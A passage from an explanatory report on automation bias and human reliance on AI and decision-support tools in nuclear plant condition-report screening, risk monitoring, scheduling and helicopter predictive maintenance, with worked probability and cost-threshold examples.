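In EPRI's example, a correct rating saves $100 (V) and a wrong one costs $2,400 (C), so the confidence threshold is 96%. Among 100 reports at that confidence, the software would rate 96 correctly, saving $9,600, and four wrongly, costing $9,600. At 95% confidence, the correct ratings would save $9,500 and the wrong ones would cost $12,000.

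The formula is sound, but a plant can't easily estimate C. EPRI notes that estimates usually include only direct costs, such as correcting the rating later and sending staff to the wrong job. They leave out the cost of misrating the rare report that would have led someone to a failing safety system. If such cases raise the average cost of an error to $100,000, the threshold becomes 99.9%. The cost also depends on the direction of the error. Somebody will look into a minor problem that software rates as serious and discover the mistake, but perhaps nobody will look into a serious problem rated as minor. A plant should therefore demand much more confidence to accept a low rating than a high one.

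The calculation also assumes that ratings with 96% confidence are right 96% of the time. EPRI warns that confidence figures are almost always somewhat off, and that a model that has memorised its training data will give figures that are too high. It advises plants to start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it slowly. It also suggests rules that send certain reports to people whatever the confidence, such as those about safety culture or written by auditors.

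Exelon, then the largest US nuclear operator, presented different thresholds to the regulator. Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges (2021), in *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project*, describe a model that estimates the probability that a report concerns a significant problem. Above 80%, the report goes to a committee. Between 50% and 80%, it goes to the engineer responsible for the system. Below 50%, nobody reviews it further, which is alarming if taken literally, because such a report could have a 45% chance of being significant. By EPRI's formula, a 50% threshold makes sense only if wrongly dropping a report is no worse than reading one.

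The percentages probably shouldn't be taken literally, because part of Exelon's model scores words and short phrases with a method whose confidence figures EPRI considers hard to interpret. The test results are a better guide to how safe the rule is. Only 0.1–0.2% of the reports were in the category that mattered, so a model that labeled every report harmless would have been 99.8% accurate. Alvey and colleagues therefore measured misses and false alarms separately. In testing, a neural network alone missed 6% of the significant reports, and 3% of its warnings were false. The combined model missed 2%, but 20% of its warnings were false.

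Suppose a plant has 10,000 reports a year, 20 of them significant, and the model does as well as it did in testing. The neural network alone would miss about one significant report a year. The combined model would miss one every two or three years, in exchange for about five false alarms a year. That seems a very good trade, since a plant could tolerate far more false alarms. Even 100 a year would give the committee only two extra reports to read each week. However, if significant cases were more common in Exelon's test reports than in its everyday ones, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings in daily use than they did in testing.

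### MIRACLE and the trouble with moving a model

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory developed MIRACLE (Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries), software that gives a confidence score for whether a report concerns a condition adverse to quality. Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues describe the software in *MIRACLE* and expect it to save a plant the equivalent of several full-time staff. The laboratory has also used it to find topics that recur across many reports, which may reveal patterns that people would miss when reading reports one at a time.

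MIRACLE's developers wanted to know whether one model could serve several plants. Alvey and colleagues give results for two utilities:

| | Model from utility 1 | Model from utility 2 | Model from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports from utility 1** | 84% | 75% | Over 85% |
| **Reports from utility 2** | 77% | 90% | Over 90% |

Each model did much worse on the other utility's reports. Pooling the data removed the loss and may have brought a small gain. A plant that buys a model trained elsewhere should therefore test it on its own reports before relying on the supplier's accuracy figure.

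Part of the difficulty is that models learn local habits. EPRI gives the example of a plant that renames "Mechanical Maintenance B" as "Valve Maintenance One". A person who hears about the change adapts at once, but a model may make wrong predictions until someone retrains it. Other clues are less tied to one plant but still unreliable. *Automated screening, remediation, and disposition of issues in energy facilities*, a patent, counts the number of words in a report among the signs of severity, on the theory that people write less about minor problems. That may well hold across thousands of reports, but a tired worker may describe a serious leak in six words, and a screener who knows that worker has good reason to overrule the score. The patented system can also label a report "uncertain", so the screener at least knows which reports to check.

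### What utilities did with the scores

EPRI recommends that plants introduce automatic screening in five stages: agreeing on the data and goals, testing the model on old reports, showing its recommendations to the committee, letting a small share of reports skip the committee, and then expanding that share. One utility with about 20,000 reports a year roughly followed these stages. It showed its committee the recommendations for a year or more before letting the first 10% of reports skip review. The share later reached about 20%, or some 4,000 reports a year, and the utility reported 100% accuracy on severity.

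That 100% is hard to interpret. EPRI found that none of the utilities it surveyed monitored their systems as they would other important software, and most relied on later human review to catch mistakes. If a later reviewer sees a rating already filled in and has no reason to doubt it, an error may survive and count as a success. Audits in which people rate a sample of the automated reports, without knowing they were automated, would give better evidence.

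The recommendation stage has the same weakness. EPRI suggests measuring accuracy by recording which of the software's suggestions the committee changes. But a committee with 30 reports to finish in a morning might, like the people in the annotation experiment described earlier, accept a doubtful rating to avoid the work of correcting it. The measured accuracy would then be too high, and the plant might let more reports skip review as a result. The wrong ratings would also enter the next model's training data. EPRI warns against training on fully automated ratings for this reason, and the warning also applies to suggestions that people accepted too easily.

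Another utility, whose plant spent $112 on each report, seems to have moved faster than its results justified. The plant trained IBM's Watson on 750 past reports in which staff had marked the important phrases. Watson at first matched both the plant's priority and severity ratings on 62.1% of reports, and on 80.0% after more training. In August 2020 the committee began to review only exceptions, and the plant used the system to eliminate its screening meeting. EPRI informally estimates that people make 95–99% of such decisions correctly. At 80% agreement, about 1,800 of the plant's 9,000 reports a year would have at least one rating that differed from the committee's. Some of those differences may be matters of opinion, but that is a lot to leave to a review of exceptions.

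The plant put its new cost at about $13 a report. For 9,000 reports, that comes to $117,000, slightly less than the software's $125,000 annual fee. The $13 figure therefore seems to include little or nothing for checking the ratings or dealing with wrong ones.

Plants can also rely too little on these tools. EPRI describes managers who refuse to automate any report if there is any risk of an error, although the committee makes errors too. At the utility with 20,000 reports, staff who assigned trend codes, which group reports by type of problem, first had to copy each report into a separate web page to get a suggestion. Some kept coding by hand, perhaps more because of this extra step than because they distrusted the tool. Wrong trend codes are fairly easy to correct, and the utility later automated all trend coding.

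### Calculating the risk of taking a pump out

Unlike a condition report, which concerns something that has already happened, a risk monitor is for work that a plant is about to do. It recalculates the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor core. The software uses a model of how combinations of failures could lead to such an accident.

Suppose the normal frequency is 2 in 100,000 a year, and taking out a cooling pump raises it to 12 in 100,000. The increase is 10 in 100,000 a year, but the pump will be out for only 72 hours, and a year has 8,760. The added probability of core damage is

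(12 − 2) / 100,000 × 72 / 8,760 ≈ 8.2 in 10 million.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2024) calls this the incremental core damage probability and uses it to judge maintenance because it accounts for how long the plant stays in that condition. If the work takes 90 hours, this probability is about 1.03 in a million.

That level matters because of NUMARC 93-01, the industry guideline on maintenance that the NRC endorses. It divides planned work into three bands:

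| Added core damage probability | What the plant should do |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Use normal work controls |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Consider factors that the number leaves out, and take actions to manage the risk |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Not normally enter this condition by choice |

The pump job enters the middle band after 87.6 hours and the top one after 876 hours, or about five weeks. Plants apply similar bands, with limits one-tenth as high, to the probability of a large early release of radioactive material. They should also think carefully before choosing to enter any condition with a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 a year, however briefly.

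The bands still leave much to judgement. The software doesn't account for a storm that might threaten the power lines tomorrow, or for the chance that the work itself could accidentally shut down the reactor, unless someone has put that into the model. Staff must also decide how to manage the risk. They might brief the control room and postpone other work that could disable the backup pump. Putting spare parts beside the pump beforehand could shorten the job by hours. The NRC expects a plant's risk assessment to help it identify risky jobs and shorten them, so checking only the colour of the band isn't enough.

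The 87.6-hour limit is also arbitrary. A planner who has estimated 90 hours could cut the estimate to 86, and the job would drop into the lowest band without becoming any safer. Splitting the job into two 45-hour jobs would put each well below the limit, at about 5.1 in 10 million, and leave the total risk unchanged. A supervisor who accepts the low band without asking about the estimate may be showing automation bias, but the planner isn't, because the planner isn't deferring to the tool.

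Wrong inputs can do more harm. Suppose an emergency generator is also out for 48 of the 72 hours, but nobody has entered the outage in the tool. With both machines out, the core damage frequency is 62 in 100,000 a year. The added probability is then about 3.6 in a million, but the screen still shows 0.82 in a million. When the NRC finds that a plant has underestimated its risk this way, it subtracts the flawed figure from the correct one, which here gives a difference of about 2.7 in a million. A shift supervisor who has just walked past the dismantled generator has strong evidence that the displayed figure is wrong, and accepting it anyway would be a commission error.

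An experienced operator can offer much weaker evidence against the model itself. Thirty years of taking pumps out of service without an accident can't show that the added risk is zero, because a one-in-a-million risk would produce the same record. The software deserves a lot of deference on the size of that risk, even from someone who knows the plant well. The operator's knowledge is most valuable for things the operator can check, such as what is out of service, how long the job will take and how quickly a crew could get the pump running again.

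### Schedules and the options they hide

The risk of a job also depends on what else the plant schedules at the same time. Scheduling is one part of work management, the process that takes a job from the first report to the final paperwork. Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence*, divided this process into six phases and identified 131 steps that AI could automate. They estimated the savings for one reactor:

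| Phase | What staff do | Current cost a year | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Assess unexpected problems | $1.53 million | 57.6% |
| Scoping | Define the work | $2.50 million | 85.2% |
| Planning | Assemble instructions and other documents | $7.79 million | 99.1% |
| Scheduling | Assign times, crews and resources | $1.96 million | 67.2% |
| Execution | Do the work | $4.45 million | 40.1% |
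| Post-execution | Record the findings | $0.16 million | 84.4% |

Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that AI could save a total of $14.5 million a year, although the savings for the six phases add up to about $14.0 million. They find that some of the most valuable functions, including reviewing and generating documents, are not ready for use, while comparison and classification are closer to being ready.

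The planning estimate leaves very little time for checking. If AI saves 99.1% of the cost, about $70,000 a year remains, or $35 for each of 2,000 jobs. That might pay for half an hour or less of a planner's time. Review has the highest estimated saving of any function, at around $4.0 million. If a plant automates both the writing and the review of instructions, the maintainer doing the job may be the first person to read them carefully.

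Even careful checking of a schedule may not show that a better one was available. Suppose that staff have entered both the pump and the generator correctly this time. The pump needs 72 hours and the generator 48. With only the generator out, the core damage frequency is 8 in 100,000 a year. The scheduler can overlap the two jobs or place one after the other.

| | Time to finish both | Added core damage probability |
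|---|---|---|
| **Jobs overlap** | 72 hours | 3.6 in a million |
| **Generator follows pump** | 120 hours | 1.2 in a million |

If the software is set to finish as early as possible while staying below 1 in 100,000, it will propose the overlap. The planner sees a feasible schedule in the middle band, with crews and parts available, and reasonably approves it. The screen doesn't show that two more days would have cut the added risk by two-thirds. The plant might still prefer the overlap, for example if a storm is due on the fourth day, but the planner needs to see both options to decide how much risk to accept for finishing two days earlier.

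This isn't automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, because the planner never saw the rejected schedule. An ordinary log of overrides won't show the problem, since the planner had no reason to override anything. Finding it requires asking what goal the software was given and which limits it treated as fixed.

Naval shipyards are introducing scheduling software on a large scale. In December 2025 the US Navy announced Ship OS, a $448 million programme to bring Palantir's software to shipbuilders, public shipyards and suppliers. The Navy said a pilot at the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat had cut schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. It also said that reviews of materials at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, which repairs submarines, had dropped from weeks to less than an hour.

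Those figures measure speed, not whether the new schedules were better or how often planners changed them. A planner who spends 160 hours on a schedule will consider and reject many alternatives, and may remember along the way that two crews can't weld and paint in the same compartment. A planner who receives the finished schedule in 10 minutes won't know which alternatives were rejected or why. But the planner could use the time saved to run the software a dozen times with different goals and compare the results, which would have been impossible by hand. Whether the tool leads planners to consider fewer alternatives or more may depend on whether the shipyard leaves time for those extra runs.

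Either way, the output depends on data that people supply. According to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), energy consultant Yavuz Arik argues that nuclear plants need human engineers to make sure the data are accurate, and that AI can then help. Scheduling data include guesses about how long work will take. If a supervisor adds an unneeded day to every estimate as a margin, the software will build that day into the schedule.

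### Language-model assistants for the US fleet

The newest tools answer questions in ordinary language. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports the August launch of NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, after plants had tested it for six months. Atomic Canyon developed it with EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that promotes safety. By October, operators of most of the 94 US reactors had accepted an offer to bring AI into their operations, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Nuclearn, the company that wrote EPRI's screening guidance, claims more than 65 US partners.

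Southern Nuclear, which operates reactors in Georgia and Alabama, has built several assistants with Microsoft Copilot. Burkett (2025), in *AI at work*, describes three that support maintenance teams. Southern Nuclear's *Empowering People, Enhancing Operations* covers other tools, some of which predict or rate things and may not use language models. The tools differ in how much of the decision they leave to the worker.

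| Tool | What the worker gets | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| NIVA Knowledge Assistant | Answers from regulations, standards and technical reports | Retrieves |
| NIVA Operating Experience Assistant | Records of relevant past events | Retrieves |
| NIVA troubleshooting assistant, in development | Plans for dealing with degraded equipment | Recommends |
| Nuclearn's assistant | Past solutions and help with regulatory paperwork | Retrieves and drafts |
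| Southern Nuclear's operating experience agent | The company's own records of past events | Retrieves |
| Southern Nuclear's safety agent | Safety procedures and federal workplace guidance | Retrieves |
| Southern Nuclear's performance improvement agent | Help in writing improvement plans | Drafts and recommends |
| Southern Nuclear's condition report tool | A predicted trend, priority and responsible manager | Rates |

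Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Utility Dive that retrieving records is "a low-risk environment". It is less risky than telling a technician which valve to close, because a worker can read an old report and judge whether it applies. But retrieval can still influence a diagnosis. If the assistant finds three past failures of a pump seal, the technician will probably start with the seal, even though no one has recommended doing so.

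A missing document is harder to notice than a wrong one. Suppose the assistant misses a record of the same fault because it uses an old name for the pump. The technician may conclude that the fault has never happened before, which is an omission error. Checking an answer's cited sources will expose a false statement, but it won't reveal the missing record. Southern Nuclear also encourages staff to use Copilot to "find fatal flaws in procedures". Any flaw it finds is useful because an engineer can verify it. If it finds none, the engineer learns much less and may be tempted to skip a careful reading.

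Recommendations need stronger evidence, which can be scarce. Southern Nuclear has been developing a model that uses weather, equipment history and sensor readings to predict sudden reactor shutdowns and losses of power. The company calls this a "shoot for Mars scenario" and is reconsidering which kind of model to use. Well-run reactors seldom shut down suddenly, so such a model has few examples to learn from, and operators would have few chances to find out whether to trust it.

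The IEEE Spectrum article stresses that the NIVA and Nuclearn language models give their output to humans and are kept away from plant operations. This is accurate about their connection to the reactor, but their advice can still affect the plant through the people who follow it. NIVA's troubleshooting assistant will make that effect more direct. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) gives the assistant's purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". World Nuclear News reported in August that a pilot was due later in 2026. A technician who uses the assistant will get a proposed course of action along with the documents, and will have to decide how much independent diagnosis to do first.

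## Working out when an expert should follow an alert

How much a maintainer's own diagnosis should count against an alert depends on how often each is right and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Guo and colleagues count following the tool as a mistake if their ideal decision-maker, who knows how reliable each source is, would have overruled it, even if the tool turns out to be right.

### Why most alerts are false

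Suppose a fleet has 1,000 gearboxes, and five are about to fail, meaning that they will fail before the next planned inspection. A tool catches 90% of the failing gearboxes and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. On average it flags 4.5 failing gearboxes and 49.75 healthy ones, or about 54 in all. The share of alerts that are true is

4.5 / (4.5 + 49.75) ≈ 8.3%.

A maintainer who acts on every alert will therefore replace a healthy gearbox about 11 times out of 12. An alert is still informative, because it raises the chance of failure from 0.5% to 8.3%. Most alerts are false because healthy gearboxes outnumber failing ones 199 to 1.

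The example's figures are close to the US Army's targets for its helicopters. *Aeronautical Design Standard 79-A Handbook For Conditioned Based Maintenance Systems* (Cruce and Lewis, 2010) sets a target of 90% detection and a false positive rate of at most 5% "at the time of component removal". That phrase could mean that the tool flags at most 5% of healthy parts, or that at most 5% of the parts crews remove are healthy. The second requirement is far stricter. To meet it in this fleet, the tool could flag only about one in 4,200 healthy gearboxes. If the airline that reported over 95% valid prompts to GAO meant that those prompts predicted coming failures, its tool would need to flag healthy parts about as rarely, unless its parts fail much more often than these gearboxes.

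### What a clean inspection adds

The maintainer now inspects the gearboxes that the tool flagged. The inspection catches 80% of faults and clears 90% of healthy units. It therefore misses 0.9 of the 4.5 failing gearboxes and clears about 44.8 of the healthy ones. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of failure is

0.9 / (0.9 + 44.8) ≈ 2.0%.

If the inspection finds a fault, the chance that the alert is right rises to 42%. A clean inspection is good evidence against the alert, and a maintainer who then leaves the gearbox in will be right 98% of the time. The remaining 2% risk is still four times that of an average gearbox in the fleet, and whether it is acceptable depends on the consequences of missing a fault and of removing a sound gearbox.

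### The cost threshold

Let C be the cost of replacing the gearbox, F the cost of a failure and p the chance of one. Replacing the gearbox costs C for certain. Leaving it in costs pF on average. Replacement is cheaper when C is less than pF, so the maintainer should replace the gearbox when

p > C / F.

If replacement costs $50,000 and a failure costs $5 million, the threshold is 1%. The maintainer should replace the gearbox despite the clean inspection, because the 2% probability of failure is above the threshold. If a failure costs $1 million, the threshold is 5%, and the maintainer should leave the gearbox in. The table applies the rule to every combination of alert and inspection.

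| Alert? | Inspection | Failing | Healthy | Chance of failure | If failure costs $5 million | If failure costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | Finds a fault | 3.6 | 5.0 | 42% | Replace | Replace |
| **Yes** | Finds nothing | 0.9 | 44.8 | 2.0% | Replace | Leave in |
| **No** | Finds a fault | 0.4 | 94.5 | 0.42% | Leave in | Leave in |
| **No** | Finds nothing | 0.1 | 850.7 | 0.012% | Leave in | Leave in |

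At $5 million, a maintainer who follows the alert after a clean inspection isn't showing automation bias, even though 49 out of 50 gearboxes removed this way will be healthy. At $1 million, the maintainer would be giving the tool too much weight.

A maintainer can easily learn the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose a failure costs $5 million and the maintainer overrides all of the roughly 46 alerts that follow a clean inspection. This saves $2.3 million in replacements but costs an average of $4.5 million in failures. However, there is about a 40% chance that none of those gearboxes will fail, and the maintainer may then conclude that the tool is useless.

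### When the tool gives no alert

The tool gives no alert for about 946 gearboxes. On average, 0.5 of these are failing, or about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in 200 across the whole fleet. If an inspection then finds a fault in one of them, the chance that it is failing rises to 0.42%, which is still too low to justify replacement unless a failure costs about $12 million or more. The loss of a military helicopter and its crew could easily cost more than that.

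But the advice to leave the gearbox in looks wrong if the maintainer has just found a cracked gear tooth. The 0.42% figure is based on the average for all inspections, whether they find a faint noise or a crack. Healthy gearboxes sometimes make odd noises, but they don't have cracked teeth. A maintainer with an unusually strong finding should instead go by how reliable that finding is. The same applies to an alert triggered by a vibration reading far above the limit.

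A supervisor can also use these numbers to judge whether someone is complacent. If a failure costs $5 million, inspecting gearboxes without alerts won't change any decision to replace one, so skipping those inspections is reasonable. If it costs $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and the maintainer should act on the inspection's findings. Inspecting all 946 gearboxes would then save about $3.3 million on average, or $3,400 per inspection, so skipping a $500 inspection would be complacent.

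This assumes that the tool is receiving data. If the sensor is unplugged, the chance of failure stays at 1 in 200 even when there is no alert. *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings* (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016) lists the conditions for replacing certain tail rotor bearings when monitoring shows a need, instead of after a fixed 2,750 hours. Crews must download and review the data every 25 hours. If the monitoring unit stops working after a healthy reading, they have 50 hours to restore it before the fixed limit applies again.

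### What the tool and the maintainer add to each other

Guo and colleagues also measure how much there is to gain from having both recommendations. Their baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the tool or always following the person. Their benchmark is the best result that anyone could get by choosing between the two case by case. For the 1,000 gearboxes, leaving out the cost of inspections, the average costs are:

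| Policy | If failure costs $5 million | If failure costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Never replace a gearbox early** | $25.0 million | $5.0 million |
| **Always follow the inspection** | $10.2 million | $6.2 million |
| **Always follow the tool** | $5.2 million | $3.2 million |
| **Choose the better recommendation each time** | $5.2 million | $1.8 million |

At $5 million, the ideal decision-maker follows the tool in every disagreement, so the inspection doesn't change any decision. At $1 million, inspecting only the gearboxes with alerts saves about $1.4 million, so each of those inspections is worth up to $25,500. Always following the inspection is worse than doing nothing, because the maintainer would replace about 100 healthy gearboxes to prevent four failures.

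Before an organisation tells its maintainers to "use their judgement", it should work out whether their judgement can improve the decision. If it can't, the instruction mainly gives them opportunities to override good advice. An extra test may help more, such as an oil analysis that detects faults the usual inspection misses.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that replacement prevents the failure, but the new gearbox may be defective, or the crew may fit it badly. If one new gearbox in 100 also failed before the next inspection, replacement would lower the risk only from about 2% to 1%. If a failure costs $5 million, the benefit would be slightly less than $50,000, and the maintainer should leave the old gearbox in.

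The rule also ignores what happens after the next inspection. In *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) warn that a version used by earlier researchers isn't optimal for this reason. If a gearbox is due for replacement next month, replacing it today gives up only a month of use, so the real cost is well below $50,000 and a much lower chance of failure would justify it.

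Finally, the rule treats the accuracy figures as known. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of healthy gearboxes rather than 5%, the chance of failure after a clean inspection is just under 1%, and the maintainer should override the alert even if a failure costs $5 million. The inspection's 80% detection rate may also be wrong, particularly for an early warning. An inspection that catches 80% of advanced faults might catch only 20% of those that have barely begun. A clean result would then lower the chance of failure only from 8.3% to 7.4%, and the maintainer should replace the gearbox even if a failure costs only $1 million. An experienced maintainer who has seldom missed a worn gearbox may find this hard to accept, but that record comes mostly from faults that were already visible.

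### When the two judgements are not independent

The 2% and 42% figures also hold only if the tool's errors make the maintainer's errors neither more nor less likely, both among healthy gearboxes and among failing ones. This independence often fails when the maintainer sees the alert first. Suppose that knowing about the alert makes maintainers report a fault in half the cases where they would otherwise have found nothing. They then confirm 31 of the 54 alerts instead of about nine, and the chance of failure when both agree drops from 42% to 13%. A supervisor who still takes agreement to mean a 42% chance of failure is counting part of the tool's evidence twice.

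The alert can also make a maintainer less careful. Someone who expects another false alarm might catch only 40% of faults and clear 95% of healthy gearboxes. A clean inspection would then leave a 5.4% chance of failure, enough to justify replacement even at $1 million. A judge-first procedure can help with both problems, though it is awkward when the alert prompted the inspection.

A check that relies on the same sensor as the alert has a similar problem, even if the maintainer hasn't seen the alert. On the helicopters that Prinzinger and Rickmeyer describe, an accelerometer at each bearing measures vibration, and the monitoring unit turns its signal into alerts. The maintainer sees the results at a ground station. Checking an alert against the vibration trend there adds little, because both come from the same signal. If this check confirmed every alert, the chance of failure would stay at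 8.3%.

Suppose instead that loose accelerometers cause 30 of the 50 or so false alerts, and the maintainer's check uses the same accelerometers and wrongly confirms all 30. The chance of failure when the tool and maintainer agree would then be only 10%. Temperature sensors, metal-chip detectors and lubricant inspections, all of which the Army still uses, are better checks because a loose accelerometer doesn't affect them.

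Dependence can also make a clean inspection more reassuring. Suppose the inspection misses every fault that the tool misses. To catch 80% of all faults, it must then catch 89% of those that trigger alerts, so a clean inspection after an alert leaves a 1.1% chance of failure instead of 2%. But a gearbox with no alert and a clean inspection is five times as likely to fail as the table shows.

### Why the tool's accuracy is hard to know

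Someone still has to check whether the tool catches 90% of failing gearboxes. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2010), in *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, describe what they call the paradox of prognostics, the prediction of how long equipment will last. Acting on a prediction prevents anyone from finding out whether it was correct, but ignoring it risks letting the equipment fail. Very few aircraft engine faults progress to failure, because crews intervene first.

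A tool's detection rate is harder to establish when failures are rare. A tool that catches exactly 90% of failures has about a 10% chance of catching 22 in a row, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. Showing with 90% confidence that a tool catches at least 90% of failures therefore requires 22 detections without a miss, as Prinzinger and Rickmeyer also report. If the tool misses one, 38 cases are needed. At five failing gearboxes per inspection period, collecting 22 cases would take more than four periods, and someone would have to confirm that each gearbox was failing.

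Early replacement also spoils the data used to train models. *Dependability of Sensor Networks for Industrial Prognostics and Health Management* (2017) points out that records may list preventive maintenance as a failure. If crews replace pumps at 1,000 hours and the replacements are recorded as failures, a model trained on those records may predict that pumps fail at 1,000 hours. Its predictions will then match the old replacement schedule, so the model may look accurate.

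Correctly labelled records of early replacements can still be much less informative than complete records. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates the difference for a part that wears like a bearing, with most of the visible deterioration near the end of its life. If observation stops after 60% of each part's life, a model needs 13 times as many parts to learn as much as it would from complete records. If observation stops halfway, the model needs 32 times as many. A cautious maintenance programme may therefore have decades of records that contain little information about how its bearings fail. For a part whose deterioration follows an exponential curve, however, stopping at 60% loses only 4% of the information.

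### What researchers offer instead

Engineers can check an alert by dismantling the part that was removed. According to Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, Army engineers did this with 14 suspect main rotor bearings between 2007 and 2011. Three needed immediate replacement, seven showed some deterioration and four were healthy. Of eight tail rotor bearings from 2009 to 2011, seven were healthy and one had deteriorated somewhat. For the main rotor bearings, 21% of alerts were correct if only bearings needing immediate replacement count, and 71% were correct if any deterioration counts. An organisation should define a correct alert before dismantling the parts.

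A teardown shows a part's condition but not when it would have failed. If crews examine only parts with alerts, they also learn nothing about the faults the tool missed. The Army has considered treating parts as healthy without a teardown if their readings stay healthy for enough flight hours. That is reasonable only if a real fault would become apparent in some other way within those hours, because otherwise the only evidence that the tool is right comes from the tool itself.

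Engineers can also use seeded fault testing, in which they deliberately damage parts and run them on a test stand. This produces failures without risking an aircraft, but an artificial fault may not behave like a natural one. The Army combined test-stand and aircraft readings from 22 tail rotor bearings. Three needed immediate replacement and 19 were healthy. It fitted a statistical curve to the vibration readings from the three that needed replacing and calculated that an alert threshold of 31.91 g would meet its target of 90% detection with 90% confidence. In this sample, that threshold catches all three and wrongly flags one of the 19 healthy ones.

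On their own, three detections out of three would show with 90% confidence only that the tool catches more than about 46% of faults. The stronger claim depends on the curve, which is based on three bearings. The Army handbook that Cruce and Lewis describe also requires at least three correct detections for each credible way a part can fail. It partly makes up for the small number by requiring a faulty part's signal to be well outside the normal range.

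Simulation can supply many more failures. *Tackling Verification and Validation for Prognostics* (Feather, Goebel and Daigle, 2010) describes a simulation of valves used to fuel space vehicles, built because maintenance and safety rules kept real valves from running to failure. The available sensors showed only when a valve was fully open or closed, so the team could match the simulation to real opening and closing times but couldn't easily tell whether it represented every kind of damage correctly. They also planned to use inspections of partly damaged parts. A simulation can rule out a bad prediction method with little effort, but engineers need evidence from real failures to show that the simulation is accurate.

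If a simulation or test provides records of parts from first use to failure, researchers can judge a tool by the cost of the decisions it leads to. Kamariotis and colleagues divide the average maintenance cost by the average life of a part, then compare the result with the cost under perfect foresight. If a tool leads to a cost of $60 per flight hour and perfect foresight would lead to $40, the tool scores 0.5, meaning that maintenance costs 50% more than necessary. They tried the method on simulated turbofan engines. This score is more useful to a maintenance manager than the average error in hours, because being 50 hours late can cost far more than being 50 hours early.

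Clements and Bodden's *Prognostic Algorithm Verification* describes a method for Lockheed Martin that needs only two figures from a fleet's existing records, the number of parts replaced and the number that failed before being replaced. Suppose a tool is required to avoid between 95% and 99% of failures, with 90% confidence. After four unpredicted failures, it would meet the requirement only if crews had replaced between 168 and 237 parts in total. With fewer replacements, the tool may be missing too many failures, and with more, it may be calling for too many replacements. The method can't verify a tool with fewer than four failures, however many parts crews have replaced, so a very successful tool could remain unverified for years.

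More seriously, the method counts every replacement made on a prediction as a failure avoided. Suppose 40 of 8,000 gearboxes are failing, and a tool catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones. Crews would replace about 195 gearboxes after alerts, 159 of them healthy, and another four would fail without warning. Of the 199 replacements, only four would count as failures, so the tool would appear to avoid at least 95% of failures when it avoids 90%. Correcting the counts requires tearing down at least some of the replaced parts to see how many were failing.

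Clements and Bodden also suggest keeping the existing maintenance schedule at first and recording what the tool would have recommended. Crews don't act on the predictions, so this avoids the paradox that Saxena and colleagues describe. It works best where failures are tolerable or another inspection will catch them. Where the schedule already prevents nearly all failures, there will again be few failures to compare with the predictions. In 2024, *An Outline of Prognostics and Health Management Large Model* still listed validation as a major challenge because of missing data and knowledge.

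Weak evidence may be enough for a particular decision. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the detection rate, because almost all gearboxes are healthy. If the tool flags 54 out of 1,000, it can't be wrongly flagging many more than 5% of the healthy ones. If a failure costs $5 million, the maintainer should follow an alert after a clean inspection as long as the tool catches more than about 45% of failing gearboxes. Detecting three out of three failing gearboxes would be just enough to support a detection rate above that threshold.

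The number of failing gearboxes matters more in this case. If 2.5 in 1,000 are failing instead of five, the tool must catch about 91% of them to justify the same decision. A fleet's operators can estimate how many are failing from failures before they had the tool, if their records distinguish parts that failed from parts that crews replaced early.

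## Laboratory experiments on fault diagnosis and maintenance advice

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, because the experimenter decides in advance which advice will be wrong. A squadron, by contrast, may never find out whether a particular alert was right. How well the results apply to a maintainer who has already inspected a gearbox and found nothing depends largely on whether the participants also formed a judgement before seeing the advice.

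### Recording a judgement before the advice

To measure deference directly, an experimenter shows the participant the evidence about a part, such as a vibration trace and an oil sample, and records their judgement. The experimenter then shows them the tool's advice, which must be wrong in some cases, and they make a final decision.

Suppose maintainers judge 200 gearboxes this way and disagree with the tool about 60 of them.

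| | Cases | Switched to the tool's answer | Kept their own answer | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maintainer wrong, tool right** | 40 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| **Maintainer right, tool wrong** | 20 | 9 | 11 | 55% |

In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative AI reliance is 0.70 and relative self-reliance is 0.55. The maintainers corrected 28 wrong judgements and changed nine correct ones to wrong ones, so the advice raised the number of correct decisions in these 60 cases from 20 to 39.

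The nine lost judgements look like automation bias, but following the tool every time would have produced 40 correct decisions, one more than the maintainers made. The maintainers could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they switched in 70% of the cases where the tool was right and 45% of those where it was wrong. Switching equally often but at random would have produced only about 32 correct decisions.

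The cost of each mistake may matter more than the number of mistakes. Suppose that in all 60 cases the tool issued an alert after the maintainer had judged the gearbox sound. Maintainers then remove nine sound gearboxes by wrongly switching to the tool's answer, and leave 12 failing ones in aircraft by wrongly refusing to switch. If a failure costs 100 times as much as a replacement, the refusals are by far the bigger problem, but an experimenter looking only for automation bias would report the nine bad switches.

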